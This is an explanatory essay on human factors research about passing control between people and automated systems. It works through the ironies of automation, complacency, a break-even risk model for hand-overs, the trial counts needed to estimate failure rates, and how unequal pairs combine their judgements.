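# Passing control between people and machines: how to design it and when it is safe

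## What it means to pass control between a person and a machine

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen. While it is on, the driver steers and watches the road, and the machine works the throttle. If a lorry pulls out ahead, the driver presses the brake, the machine disengages, and she controls the speed herself again. Once the road clears, she presses a button and the machine resumes.

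In human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, function allocation is the decision about which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. A function is any part of the task that a designer can separate out and assign, such as holding a speed, watching a pressure gauge or deciding an insurance claim. The allocation is static if the designer settles it permanently and dynamic if it can change during the task, as with cruise control.

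A hand-over is a transfer of control from the machine to the person, as when the driver brakes and the cruise control disengages. A hand-back is a transfer from the person to the machine, as when the driver presses the button to resume cruise control. Writers use these terms differently. *Taking back control* (2019), from the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, uses "hand back the wheel" for a car returning control to its driver, which is a hand-over by the definition above. The machine starts the transfer in adaptive automation, and the person starts it in adaptable automation.

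Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes a further distinction from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns controlling a function. In shared control, they act on the same function at the same time. Power steering is shared control, and so is a lane-keeping system that adds its own torque to the driver's steering. Cruise control can be seen as traded control, since either the driver's foot or the device sets the speed. Inagaki also calls it shared control when the driver steers and a computer holds the speed, because he treats driving as one function with two complementary parts. Whether control is traded or shared therefore depends on how finely the task is divided, and saying that a driver and a car "share control" means little unless the function is specified.

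### From fixed lists to allocation that moves

Research on function allocation began with a list of eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) included it in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, where they considered how future air traffic control might divide its work between people and equipment. The list is still named after Paul Fitts, the psychologist who edited the report. The statements are given below in shortened form.

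| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with great, smooth and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Keeping a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
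| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who takes the Fitts list literally automates whatever the machine does better and leaves the rest to the person. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that the 1951 team itself warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and recognised that training and maintaining skills might also affect the decision. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains why people automate what they do, but not as a procedure for engineers.

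The procedure doesn't cover functions that both the person and the machine can do acceptably, and those are the functions that could pass between them. A general comparison of the two may also be wrong at a particular moment. Inagaki notes that people tire after long hours and struggle under time pressure, so an operator who is better than the machine in the morning may not be by late afternoon.

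His main example is an airliner. One function keeps the aircraft on its course over the ground, and another keeps it to its planned climb and descent. Pilots usually do both at take-off. In the climb they may leave the vertical function to the automation, in the cruise they often leave both, and during the descent they may take one back. If each function had to stay with either the pilots or the automation for the whole flight, there would be four possible designs, and none would be practical.

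The engineer William Rouse later recalled how researchers arrived at the alternative. In 1974 a University of Illinois project funded by the US Air Force was trying to put artificial intelligence into the cockpit. The investigators first focused on getting the technology to work, but then found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They needed a rule for who did what, and comparing the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines did not supply one. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, Rouse asked why a function should belong strictly to one performer if often either could do it acceptably. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace the idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. They also report that later experiments with adaptive automation at least partly reduced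 some known problems of automation, including uneven workload and poor awareness of the situation.

The literature now strongly favours dynamic allocation, in which the division of work between person and machine can change during operation. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed 123 sources for the agency in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025). Of these, 111 discussed how to keep the person involved, and all 111 preferred dynamic to static allocation. This agreement deserves some caution because the review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Dickerson and colleagues also left out research on driving because they thought the task too unlike running a reactor. Nearly two in five of the sources describe possible allocations without basing them on measurements. Agreement among people who propose frameworks is weaker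 evidence than a comparison of dynamic and static allocation in use.

### What automation leaves for the person

If functions can move between people and machines, a person will eventually have to take one over from a machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is harder than designers tend to assume. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room supervise a continuous industrial process.

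Her argument starts with the designer's motives. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks consist largely of watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails, and they are not the easy part of the job.

Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when the automation fails. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that point too, so the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from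 their own clumsy correction.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this. Human factors specialists call this being "out of the loop". The operator has lost track of the situation while watching the machine, and his first decisions rest on very little information.

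Bainbridge thought the operator could not avoid this by watching more closely. Citing experiments on vigilance that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if the plant's owner installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and using more factors, then the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen, and Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

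The most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may therefore require the most spending on training. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had learned on manual plants, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Her remedies depend on how much time a failure allows. If it unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. To maintain operators' skills, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Operators at one plant she knew had reached a similar view on their own, and switched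 the process to manual during night shifts when no managers were present.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on a handful of studies, and later findings do not support all of it. Christopher Wickens, writing in Hancock and colleagues, cites his own 2010 work, in which more automation improved routine performance without necessarily making people worse at dealing with failures. He suspects that clear displays, and perhaps training that prepares people for surprises, can protect them. But *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, an editorial published 35 years after Bainbridge's paper, calls her ironies as problematic for vehicles today as they were for industry and flight decks when she wrote.

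### Four difficulties and a proposal

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) extend this argument to software that helps judges, police officers and officials make decisions. They divide what Bainbridge described into four difficulties. They call the first the capacity problem, which is that the person cannot follow what the machine is doing. In high-frequency trading, for example, many more trades may go through while somebody diagnoses a fault.

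The attentional problem is that people can watch a quiet display attentively for only half an hour. Partially automated cars still have this problem because, as *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* notes, they rely on the driver for sustained monitoring. The currency problem is skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of use.

Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on the remaining problem, the attitudinal one, which is over-trust. Its main form is complacency, where a person checks a machine less because it has usually been right. They distinguish complacency from inattention because research shows that people neglect an automated task mostly when they have other work to do, and go back to checking it if the machine is less reliable. These people moved their attention elsewhere because they had judged the machine safe to leave alone. Complacency is therefore a danger with very good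 machines that still sometimes fail, and hardly arises with obviously bad ones.

Being out of the loop is a different condition, though the two often occur together. Wickens points out that people are worse at remembering actions they did not generate themselves. So a driver who distrusts her car and watches it anxiously may still understand the situation less well than if she had been driving.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that training or warnings can overcome complacency, so they propose to design around it through "dynamic/complementary allocation of function". The complementary half means splitting a decision into parts and giving the machine only those it does almost perfectly and better than a person would. The person does the rest and doesn't need to supervise the machine. The dynamic half covers parts that both can do, where control may pass in either direction. Their example is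 a driver disengaging cruise control.

Zerilli and colleagues write that transfers of control are dangerous between ill-matched agents and will work only if person and machine are "nearly equivalently proficient", with the machine perhaps slightly ahead. They state this briefly and cite no experiment for it. Their one worked case doesn't test it either. New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to have software accept simple claims automatically and send the others to staff. The software would have no power to decline a claim. Each referral could be called a hand-over of a single case, but staff hand nothing back to the software, and Zerilli and colleagues themselves say that the scheme is not dynamic.

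Neville Stanton, who had studied vehicle automation for 20 years, reported in *Driverless cars are a catch 22* (2015) that up to a third of the drivers of automated vehicles in his group's simulator studies did not recover from emergencies. Drivers of automated vehicles also took on average five times as long to brake in an emergency as people driving manually. One recurring error was believing that the car had a situation under control when it did not. Continuous feedback from the car, like the talk of a chatty co-driver, made this error much less common but did not eliminate it.

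Stanton concluded that designers should keep the driver engaged and allow gradual transfers in both directions. In another article from the same year, which Zerilli and colleagues quote, he asked for "graduated and gradual hand-over and hand-back". A graduated transfer happens in steps or through a continuous shift of authority. Both sides briefly act on the same function during the transfer, so each exchange in traded control includes a short period of shared control. Stanton's figures give good reason to worry about sudden hand-overs, but they do not compare sudden hand-overs with gradual ones, and the benefit he found came from feedback, which a designer could add to either kind.

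A designer could act on three claims from Stanton and from Zerilli and colleagues: transfers should be graduated, the person and the machine must be nearly equal in competence at the function being transferred, and transfers help to preserve the person's manual skill. On the third claim, Zerilli and colleagues say only that hand-over and hand-back "may go some way" towards easing the currency problem.

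If people need practice to keep a skill, a person who seldom takes control will gradually lose the near-equality with the machine that safe transfers are supposed to need, and each hand-over will become riskier as hand-overs become rarer. A slower transfer might make up for some of the lost skill if there is time for one.

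## Why transfers need similar competence on both sides

Zerilli and colleagues require the person and machine to be nearly equal in competence, with the machine perhaps slightly ahead, but they spend only two sentences on this condition and don't explain the reasoning. The condition concerns which of the two holds control, which is a separate question from whether an unequal pair can make good decisions together.

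### A break-even condition

Suppose a machine is steering a ship, and an officer is deciding whether to take over for the next hour. Let *m* be the chance that the machine fails during that hour if it keeps the function. Let *h* be the chance of failure for a person who is already steering and fully engaged. The officer has not been steering, so her own chance of failure is higher than *h*. She may misjudge how fast the ship is turning, or overcorrect at first. The extra chance of failure that comes from the change of control itself is the transfer cost, *t*. Taking over lowers the risk only if

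*h* + *t* < *m*

The competence gap is the difference between the failure rates of person and machine on the same function in the same situation. Handing control to the person lowers the risk only if the person's failure rate is lower than the machine's by more than the risk the transfer itself adds. (Adding the chances of failure is slightly inaccurate, but the error is negligible when they are small.)

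For a hand-back, the person starts in control. If she keeps the function, the chance of failure is *h*. If the machine takes it, the chance is *m* plus the cost of a transfer in that direction, which may differ from *t*. A driver might, for instance, lift her foot from the pedal believing that she has switched on the cruise control when she has not. With *u* for this cost, a hand-back lowers the risk only if

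*m* + *u* < *h*

The two conditions cannot normally both hold in the same situation. Adding them gives *t* + *u* < 0, which would mean that the transfers themselves reduce risk. That happens only occasionally, when whoever takes over notices something the other missed. So if a hand-over and a later hand-back are both to reduce risk, something usually has to change in between, such as the weather, the state of the machine or how tired the person is.

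If the gap between the person and the machine is smaller than the risk a transfer adds, transferring control in either direction does not reduce risk, and the safest course is to leave control where it is. A nearly equal pair falls in this range, which is awkward for the claim of Zerilli and colleagues. Near-equality cannot make a transfer reduce failures, though it can limit the harm from a transfer that people make for some other reason.

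On that reading the claim does follow. Suppose the designer will accept an increase of up to *e* in the chance of failure for the sake of the other reason. A hand-over is then acceptable if *h* + *t* is no more than *m* + *e*, and a hand-back if *m* + *u* is no more than *h* + *e*. If the two transfers add the same risk, so that *t* = *u*, both are acceptable only when the gap between *h* and *m*, in either direction, is no larger than *e* − *t*. Each agent receives control at some point, so neither can be much worse than the other. The allowed gap shrinks as *t* grows, and if *t* is larger than *e*, no pair is matched closely enough for both transfers to be acceptable.

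The argument for similar competence depends on control passing both ways in the same situation. If control passes only one way, it does no harm for the receiver to be far more competent than the agent giving it up. Zerilli and colleagues warn about ill-matched agents without saying which is weaker, but the danger is in giving control to the weaker one.

Their remark that the machine should perhaps be slightly ahead probably comes from their rule that, in high-stakes work, a machine should replace a person on part of a decision only if it is better than the person at that part. The machine must therefore be better, but only by a little, so that the person can still take over. Holding a car's speed may meet both conditions. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a looser standard for transfers, assuming only that the person and the machine can both handle a decision safely. A machine that fails once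 in 100,000 hours and a person who fails once in 10,000 might both be safe in that sense, although the person fails ten times as often.

How long the receiver keeps control also matters, because the transfer adds risk only once, while the benefit of a better agent grows with time. In an invented example, a machine driving in heavy rain fails once in 100 hours and a person once in 1,000. Each hour with the person in control therefore prevents 0.009 failures on average. If the hand-over adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, the person must keep control for a little over three minutes to offset it. If it adds a 1 in 200 chance, she needs 33 minutes, so a hand-over for a 15-minute shower increases the risk.

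### How many failures a weaker partner adds

A second invented example shows how the number of failures depends on the size of the gap in competence. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, and a person does the job 10% of the time. In 1,000 hours, the machine works for 900 and fails 0.9 times on average. If the person fails once in 800 hours, her 100 hours add 0.125 failures, and the total of 1.025 is 2.5% more than if the machine had worked throughout. If she fails once in 100 hours, she adds one failure, and the total of 1.9 is 90% more.

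In general, the proportional increase in failures is the person's share of the hours multiplied by (*h*/*m* − 1), where *h* and *m* are the person's and the machine's failures per hour. The acceptable gap in competence therefore depends on how much of the work the person does. A designer who will accept 5% more failures could give 10% of the hours to a person who fails one and a half times as often as the machine, or 1% of the hours to a person who fails six times as often. But someone who does the job for only 1% of the time gets very little practice, which may widen the gap.

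These totals do not include failures caused by transfers. Suppose the person's 100 hours come in one-hour spells, and each hand-over adds one chance in 2,000 of a failure. The 100 hand-overs then add 0.05 failures, twice the 0.025 that the well-matched person adds by being slightly worse than the machine. With ten-minute spells, there are 600 hand-overs, which add 0.3 failures. The number of transfers can therefore matter more than the gap in competence when the pair is well matched, but the gap matters far more when the person fails once in 100 hours.

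A pair can also become badly matched without the person getting any worse. If engineers improve the machine until it fails once in 10,000 hours, the person who fails once in 800 hours now fails 12.5 times as often. Giving her 10% of the hours then causes 115% more failures than leaving the machine in control throughout, up from 2.5% more in the original comparison. Machines that improve rapidly will therefore tend not to stay nearly equal to their operators.

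### Why transfers cost more as machines become more reliable

So far *t* has been fixed, but it depends on what the person was doing before the transfer. The 2017 review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and with poor accuracy.

Part of this difficulty may arise whenever people change tasks. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, review experiments in which people became slower and less accurate when they switched tasks. In a two-hour experiment with 33 people, the difference in performance between switching and continuing the same task grew over time. One experiment found no sign that fatigue made switching harder, and several found that cues and time to prepare made it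 easier. Nobody in these experiments took over from a machine, so they offer only an analogy, but they suggest that a hand-over late in a long shift may be harder than one at the start, and that a warning may help.

Complacency also makes transfers harder as the machine becomes more reliable. People check a reliable machine less, so they notice its failures later and know less about the state of the task when they take over. A machine that fails every day keeps them checking, so they are better prepared to take over.

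However, the danger from complacency does not keep rising as a machine becomes more reliable, because there are also fewer failures for the person to miss. The invented figures below show how greater complacency and fewer failures can combine.

| Machine failures in 10,000 hours | Share that the person catches | Failures that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
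| 0.1 | Almost none | 0.1 |

The person becomes a worse safeguard with each step down the table, but the number of uncaught failures rises and then falls. Improving the machine from 100 failures to 10 would make the system less safe, while improving it from 10 to 1 would make it much safer. In these figures, the danger is greatest when reliability is somewhat below near-perfect. Zerilli and colleagues describe the same pattern but give no figure for the reliability at which complacency stops mattering.

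They call this level "near perfect (better-than-human)", but a machine can be better than a human and still far from perfect. One of their examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, when 83 legal experts managed 60%. The software was still wrong a quarter of the time, so a lawyer who stopped checking it would miss many errors. The risk from complacency depends on how many failures remain for the person to miss. Whether the machine outperforms a human expert determines which of them should have the function if only one of them can.

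Designers have tried to keep people alert without making the machine worse. Zerilli and colleagues discuss an experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which people who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy were less likely to make errors by following the automation. Zerilli and colleagues also see promise in catch trials, in which the system deliberately makes errors to test whether the person is checking, but they point out that this makes a dependable system less dependable. Adding a second person to watch is less promising because people tend to put in less effort when they share the task.

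### What happened when automation failed in experiments

There is more evidence on how much of a task a machine does than on how its reliability affects what is lost in a transfer of control. Human factors researchers call this amount the degree of automation. A hospital system, for instance, could draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver it through a pump. The degree of automation rises as the machine covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

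The psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did. Conditions got tied ranks if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. This statistic is +1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if there is no relation.

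| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

When the machine did more of the task, results were better while it worked, but people did worse when it broke down and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The link between how much the machine did and how badly people performed after a breakdown was statistically significant, but only five of the nine experiments showed this pattern, and three found no relation.

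The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose what to do. Their average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation. But the average seems to come from only two of the experiments, both by members of the same team, because the other four have no result for this measure.

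The meta-analysis supports the idea that *t* rises as the machine does more, which would make hand-overs from highly automated systems harder to justify. It does not show how large *t* is, because tau measures how consistently one ranking follows another, and a small loss of performance can give the same value as a disastrous one. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. A later experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), also supports this idea. It gave people a simulated air traffic control task with either a lower or a higher degree of automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, those with less help resolved it faster.

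Professional operators may not behave the same way. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale power plant simulator, using realistic procedures. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as the degree of automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

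Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis disagreed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the automation in this experiment helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The failure the crews faced was a valve that did not close. The automation itself kept working, and more help from a working system could quite plausibly make a fault in the plant easier to manage.

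This criticism matters for transfers of control because no crew had to take over a function from a machine that had stopped doing it. The experiment therefore could not show that *t* is small. It does suggest that more automation need not harm professionals who are dealing with a fault elsewhere while their automation still works.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness because it asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When the researchers asked the operators directly about being out of the loop, their answers did follow the lumberjack pattern. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference in performance, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure.

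In their reply, Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, and they call the application of the lumberjack effect to such settings an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning had gone further in an earlier exchange, arguing that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If they are right, a designer cannot estimate *t* for a control room from experiments on students and will have to measure it with the people who will do the job.

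Experiments in which the allocation could change during the task are somewhat reassuring about *t*. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared changing allocations with fixed automation or manual work. With changing allocations, safety-related measures such as situation awareness and recovery from failures were better by about 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.55). So in these experiments the losses from transfer did not, on average, cancel the benefits. The evidence is fairly weak, since this is a conference paper by one author with approximate figures, and few of the laboratory studies could measure accidents. Johnson examined differences by industry, type of task, trigger, the information people received and who could change the allocation, but not by how closely person and machine matched, so the claim about near-equality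 remains untested.

### When unequal partners can exchange control

Average failure rates can hide situations in which a transfer would help. Suppose a self-driving car fails once in 10,000 hours on clear roads and once in 50 hours in snow, while its driver fails once in 1,000 hours on clear roads and once in 250 in snow. Over 100,000 hours of driving, 2% of them in snow, the car alone would fail about 50 times and the driver alone 106 times, so the car fails about half as often on average. But if the driver takes over whenever it snows, the total falls to about 18, not counting any failures caused by the transfers themselves.

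In this example, the driver fails ten times as often as the car on clear roads, and the car fails five times as often as the driver in snow. Passing control between them is useful because of these differences. If the snow comes in two-hour spells, there are 1,000 hand-overs and 1,000 hand-backs, and the exchange still reduces failures as long as each transfer adds less than a 1.6% chance of failure. Requiring the driver and car to be about equally competent on average would be the wrong test for this pair, and requiring it in each situation would rule out a useful exchange.

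The benefit depends on the car or driver recognising the situation in time. If between them they recognise only half the snowy hours, and the car keeps driving through the rest, total failures rise from about 18 to about 34. If neither can recognise a situation before the failure, a planned hand-over is impossible, however skilled the driver is.

The New Zealand accident claims scheme works on a similar principle. The software checks whether a claim is complete and tries to classify the accident. It then estimates the claim's complexity and how likely it is to deserve acceptance. Staff do not need to match the software's speed and accuracy on simple claims, because they handle the claims beyond its competence.

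Emergencies pose a different problem for near-equality, because the weaker agent may be the only one still able to take control. If a machine has lost the sensor it needs to stay in its lane, *m* is close to 1, and almost any driver is a better choice than the machine. Up to a third of the drivers in Stanton's simulator studies did not recover from an emergency, but a two-in-three chance of recovery is still much better than the machine's. The same reasoning can favour a mediocre machine if a pilot loses consciousness.

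Even in an emergency, a hand-over may be the wrong choice if the machine has a safer option than carrying on. One such option is a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping a car, which the machine performs to reach a safe state when nobody takes control. If stopping has a 5% chance of ending in a collision and a sudden hand-over has a 33% chance, the car should stop. Designers should therefore compare the risk of handing over with the risk of the machine's best remaining option, including a safe stop.

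A system may not be safe even if handing over control is the best option left when something goes wrong. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over ten times a year to prevent an accident, and the driver succeeds two times in three. The car will still have more than three accidents a year on average. The designer was wrong to depend on the driver in this way, even though the driver was right to take over each time.

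Now suppose the opposite case, in which person and machine each fail once in 1,000 hours, in all conditions and at every time of day. Moving the function from one to the other then does not improve safety. If there are 100 hand-overs and 100 hand-backs in 1,000 hours, and each adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, failures rise by 10%. Transfers can still give the person rest, provide cover if either is out of action, and give the person practice that helps them stay nearly equal to the machine.

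These benefits may well justify 10% more failures in some kinds of work, and the increase stays small when the person and the machine are nearly equal in competence. The person can also choose an easy moment to transfer control for rest or practice, when both failure rates are low and there is plenty of time. Rest differs slightly from the other benefits because it matters only if tiredness makes the person worse. In that case the two are not equally competent at every hour, and handing control back to the machine at the end of a long shift can itself reduce risk.

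Requiring the two sides to be nearly equal in competence is too strict as a general rule for transfers, and their competence should be compared by function and situation rather than averaged over the whole job. A transfer reduces risk if the receiver's failure rate, plus the risk added by the transfer itself, is lower than the failure rate of the best alternative. If the purpose is rest, cover or practice, the receiver may be somewhat worse, as long as the extra risk is acceptable for that purpose. The two need to be nearly equal only where control must be able to pass both ways in the same situation, and the more risk the transfer adds, the closer they have to be.

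## Measuring competence and deciding which functions may change hands

To tell whether a transfer would reduce risk, a designer needs failure rates for the person and the machine in each function and situation, and an estimate of the risk that the transfer itself adds. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, places two questions before this assessment: whether the system must be fully automatic, for safety, for example, and whether engineers can make it so. If the answer to either is no, designers have to divide the work between people and machines.

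### Splitting the task and testing both sides

On a hypothetical ship, a machine can do some of the watch officer's work. The designer first splits the watch into functions, such as holding the course, spotting other vessels, deciding how to avoid them and talking to the harbour authorities. Each function needs its own definition of failure. For avoiding other vessels, it might be passing within half a nautical mile of one. If judging whether one function has failed requires knowing how well another was done, the two probably belong together.

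The designer then lists the situations in which the officer or the machine might do better or worse, such as open sea by day, darkness, fog and crowded water. Somebody should be able to recognise each situation in advance, because otherwise nobody can plan a transfer around it.

In each situation, the officer and the machine are tested on the same cases. If the machine's record comes from calm days and the officer's from storms, the difference between their results mostly reflects the weather. Using the same cases also shows whether the two fail in the same ones. If each fails in 50 cases out of 1,000 and none of those cases overlap, a perfect rule for choosing between officer and machine would prevent every failure, but if both fail in the same 50, no exchange of control could prevent any.

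The officer needs two tests, one in which she is already in control and fully engaged, and one in which she has to take over after watching the machine for as long as she would at sea. The difference between her failure rates estimates how much the hand-over itself adds to the risk of failure. A designer who tests only engaged officers will think hand-overs are safer than they are. The machine needs a similar pair of tests, one in which it runs from the start and one in which it receives control partway through a manoeuvre.

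In the monitoring test, each hand-over has to follow a long period in which nothing goes wrong, because the test must reproduce the complacency that a reliable machine causes. If the experimenter makes the machine fail every five minutes, the test will produce plenty of hand-overs, but the officer will learn to expect them and stay alert.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose the designer wants to show that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 cases. So the designer needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

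The same calculation gives the other rows of this table. The last column shows how long the officer's monitoring test would take if each hand-over followed half an hour of watching.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time spent monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | About 30 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 15,000 hours |

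A simulator can run a machine through 3,000 cases overnight, but 1,500 hours of monitoring would take one officer most of a working year. In practice, a designer may be able to show little more than that hand-overs fail less than once in 20 or once in 100 times. The trials must also involve many officers, since 3,000 trials with three people mainly measure how those three perform.

These numbers apply to each situation separately, so testing a machine in four situations takes about 12,000 cases. They also assume the machine never fails during the test. If it fails once, the designer needs about 4,750 cases to support the same claim. A good machine can also miss the standard by chance. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases.

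Showing that one side is better than the other takes even more trials. If the machine fails once in 1,000 cases and the officer once in 500, each would need about 23,500 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference in competence between two good performers is therefore very hard to measure, and a claim that they are "nearly equal" may only reflect a test that was too small to separate them.

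A designer can reduce the testing needed by using harder cases than a ship would normally meet at sea, or by recording how close the ship came to other vessels instead of counting only failures. These shortcuts assume that performance on hard cases, or the closeness of near misses, predicts real failures. If the failure rate remains very uncertain, the cautious choice is to assume the worst plausible rate for the person or machine that would receive control, although this will sometimes rule out a useful transfer.

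### Sorting the functions

With the results in hand, the designer can sort the functions into four groups. A function may go into different groups in different situations.

| What the tests show | Who should have the function |
|---|---|
| The machine fails less often than the person, and rarely enough to work unsupervised | Machine only |
| The person fails less often than the machine, or the law requires a person to decide | Person only |
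| The better performer changes with the situation and somebody can recognise the change in time, or the two are close enough to exchange control for rest, cover or practice | Either |
| Both have time to judge each case, and their combined judgement fails less often than the better of them alone | Both together |

On the invented ship, the machine might hold a course in open water, and the officer might talk to the harbour authorities. Either might take on avoiding other vessels, depending on the traffic, and the two might work together to identify a faint radar contact. Only functions in the "either" group, such as avoiding other vessels, may change hands during the watch.

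Some results fit none of the groups. The machine may be better than the officer but still fail too often to run unsupervised. Giving it the function and telling her to monitor it would then bring back the problems Bainbridge described. The designer can split the function further and look for a part that the machine does almost perfectly, or test whether the officer and the machine do better together. If neither approach works and the failures are unacceptable, the ship should not sail with that design.

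Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, reviewed 17 studies in detail and found other ways to allocate functions. One method sets a machine's autonomy according to the estimated risk, and others move tasks according to the person's workload or trust. Their developers tried several of these methods in simulation. Workload and trust may be good reasons to move a function at a particular moment, but the receiver still has to be competent to do it.

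### What happens when an unequal pair judges together

Designers may put difficult functions in the "both together" group because two opinions seem safer than one. Most of what researchers know about unequal pairs concerns this kind of joint judgement, and the clearest result comes from an experiment that did not involve a machine.

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly more contrast than the others, and each person had to say which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured sensitivity by how sharply a person's answers changed as the difference in contrast grew.

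In their model of the conversation, *d* is the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch was in the second display and negative if it was in the first. Each person perceives *d* plus some random error, and a person's sensitivity *s* is 1 divided by the typical size (the standard deviation) of that error. The model assumes that people communicate only their confidence, meaning the difference they perceived divided by the standard deviation of their own error. This confidence has an average of *s* × *d* and a standard deviation of 1.

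The pair adds the two confidences together and chooses the second display if the total is positive. The average total is (*s*₁ + *s*₂) × *d*. If the two people's errors are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the total has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing by √2 puts the total on the same scale as one person's confidence, and the pair therefore performs like a single person whose sensitivity is

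(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

If the first person is more sensitive, the pair beats her only when *s*₂ is more than (√2 − 1)*s*₁, or about 41% of *s*₁.

Suppose the better of two people is right 84% of the time at some level of contrast. An equally good partner raises the pair's accuracy to 92%. A partner with 41% of her sensitivity, who would be right 66% of the time alone, leaves the pair's accuracy at 84%. A partner with 20% of her sensitivity, who would be right 58% of the time alone, lowers it to 80%.

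Unequal pairs can do worse than their better member in this model because they give both confidences the same weight. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) explain in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* that confidence combines how strong the impression was with how reliable the person's eyesight is, and a listener cannot separate the two. If people could communicate them separately, they could give the more reliable person more weight. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than that of the better member.

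The experiments favoured the model in which people share only their confidence. In 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity, the joint answers were better than the better member's. In another experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The pairs then did not reliably outperform their better member, and most of those whose weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse than the stronger one alone. A straight line fitted to the results puts the break-even point at about 43%, very close to the model's prediction.

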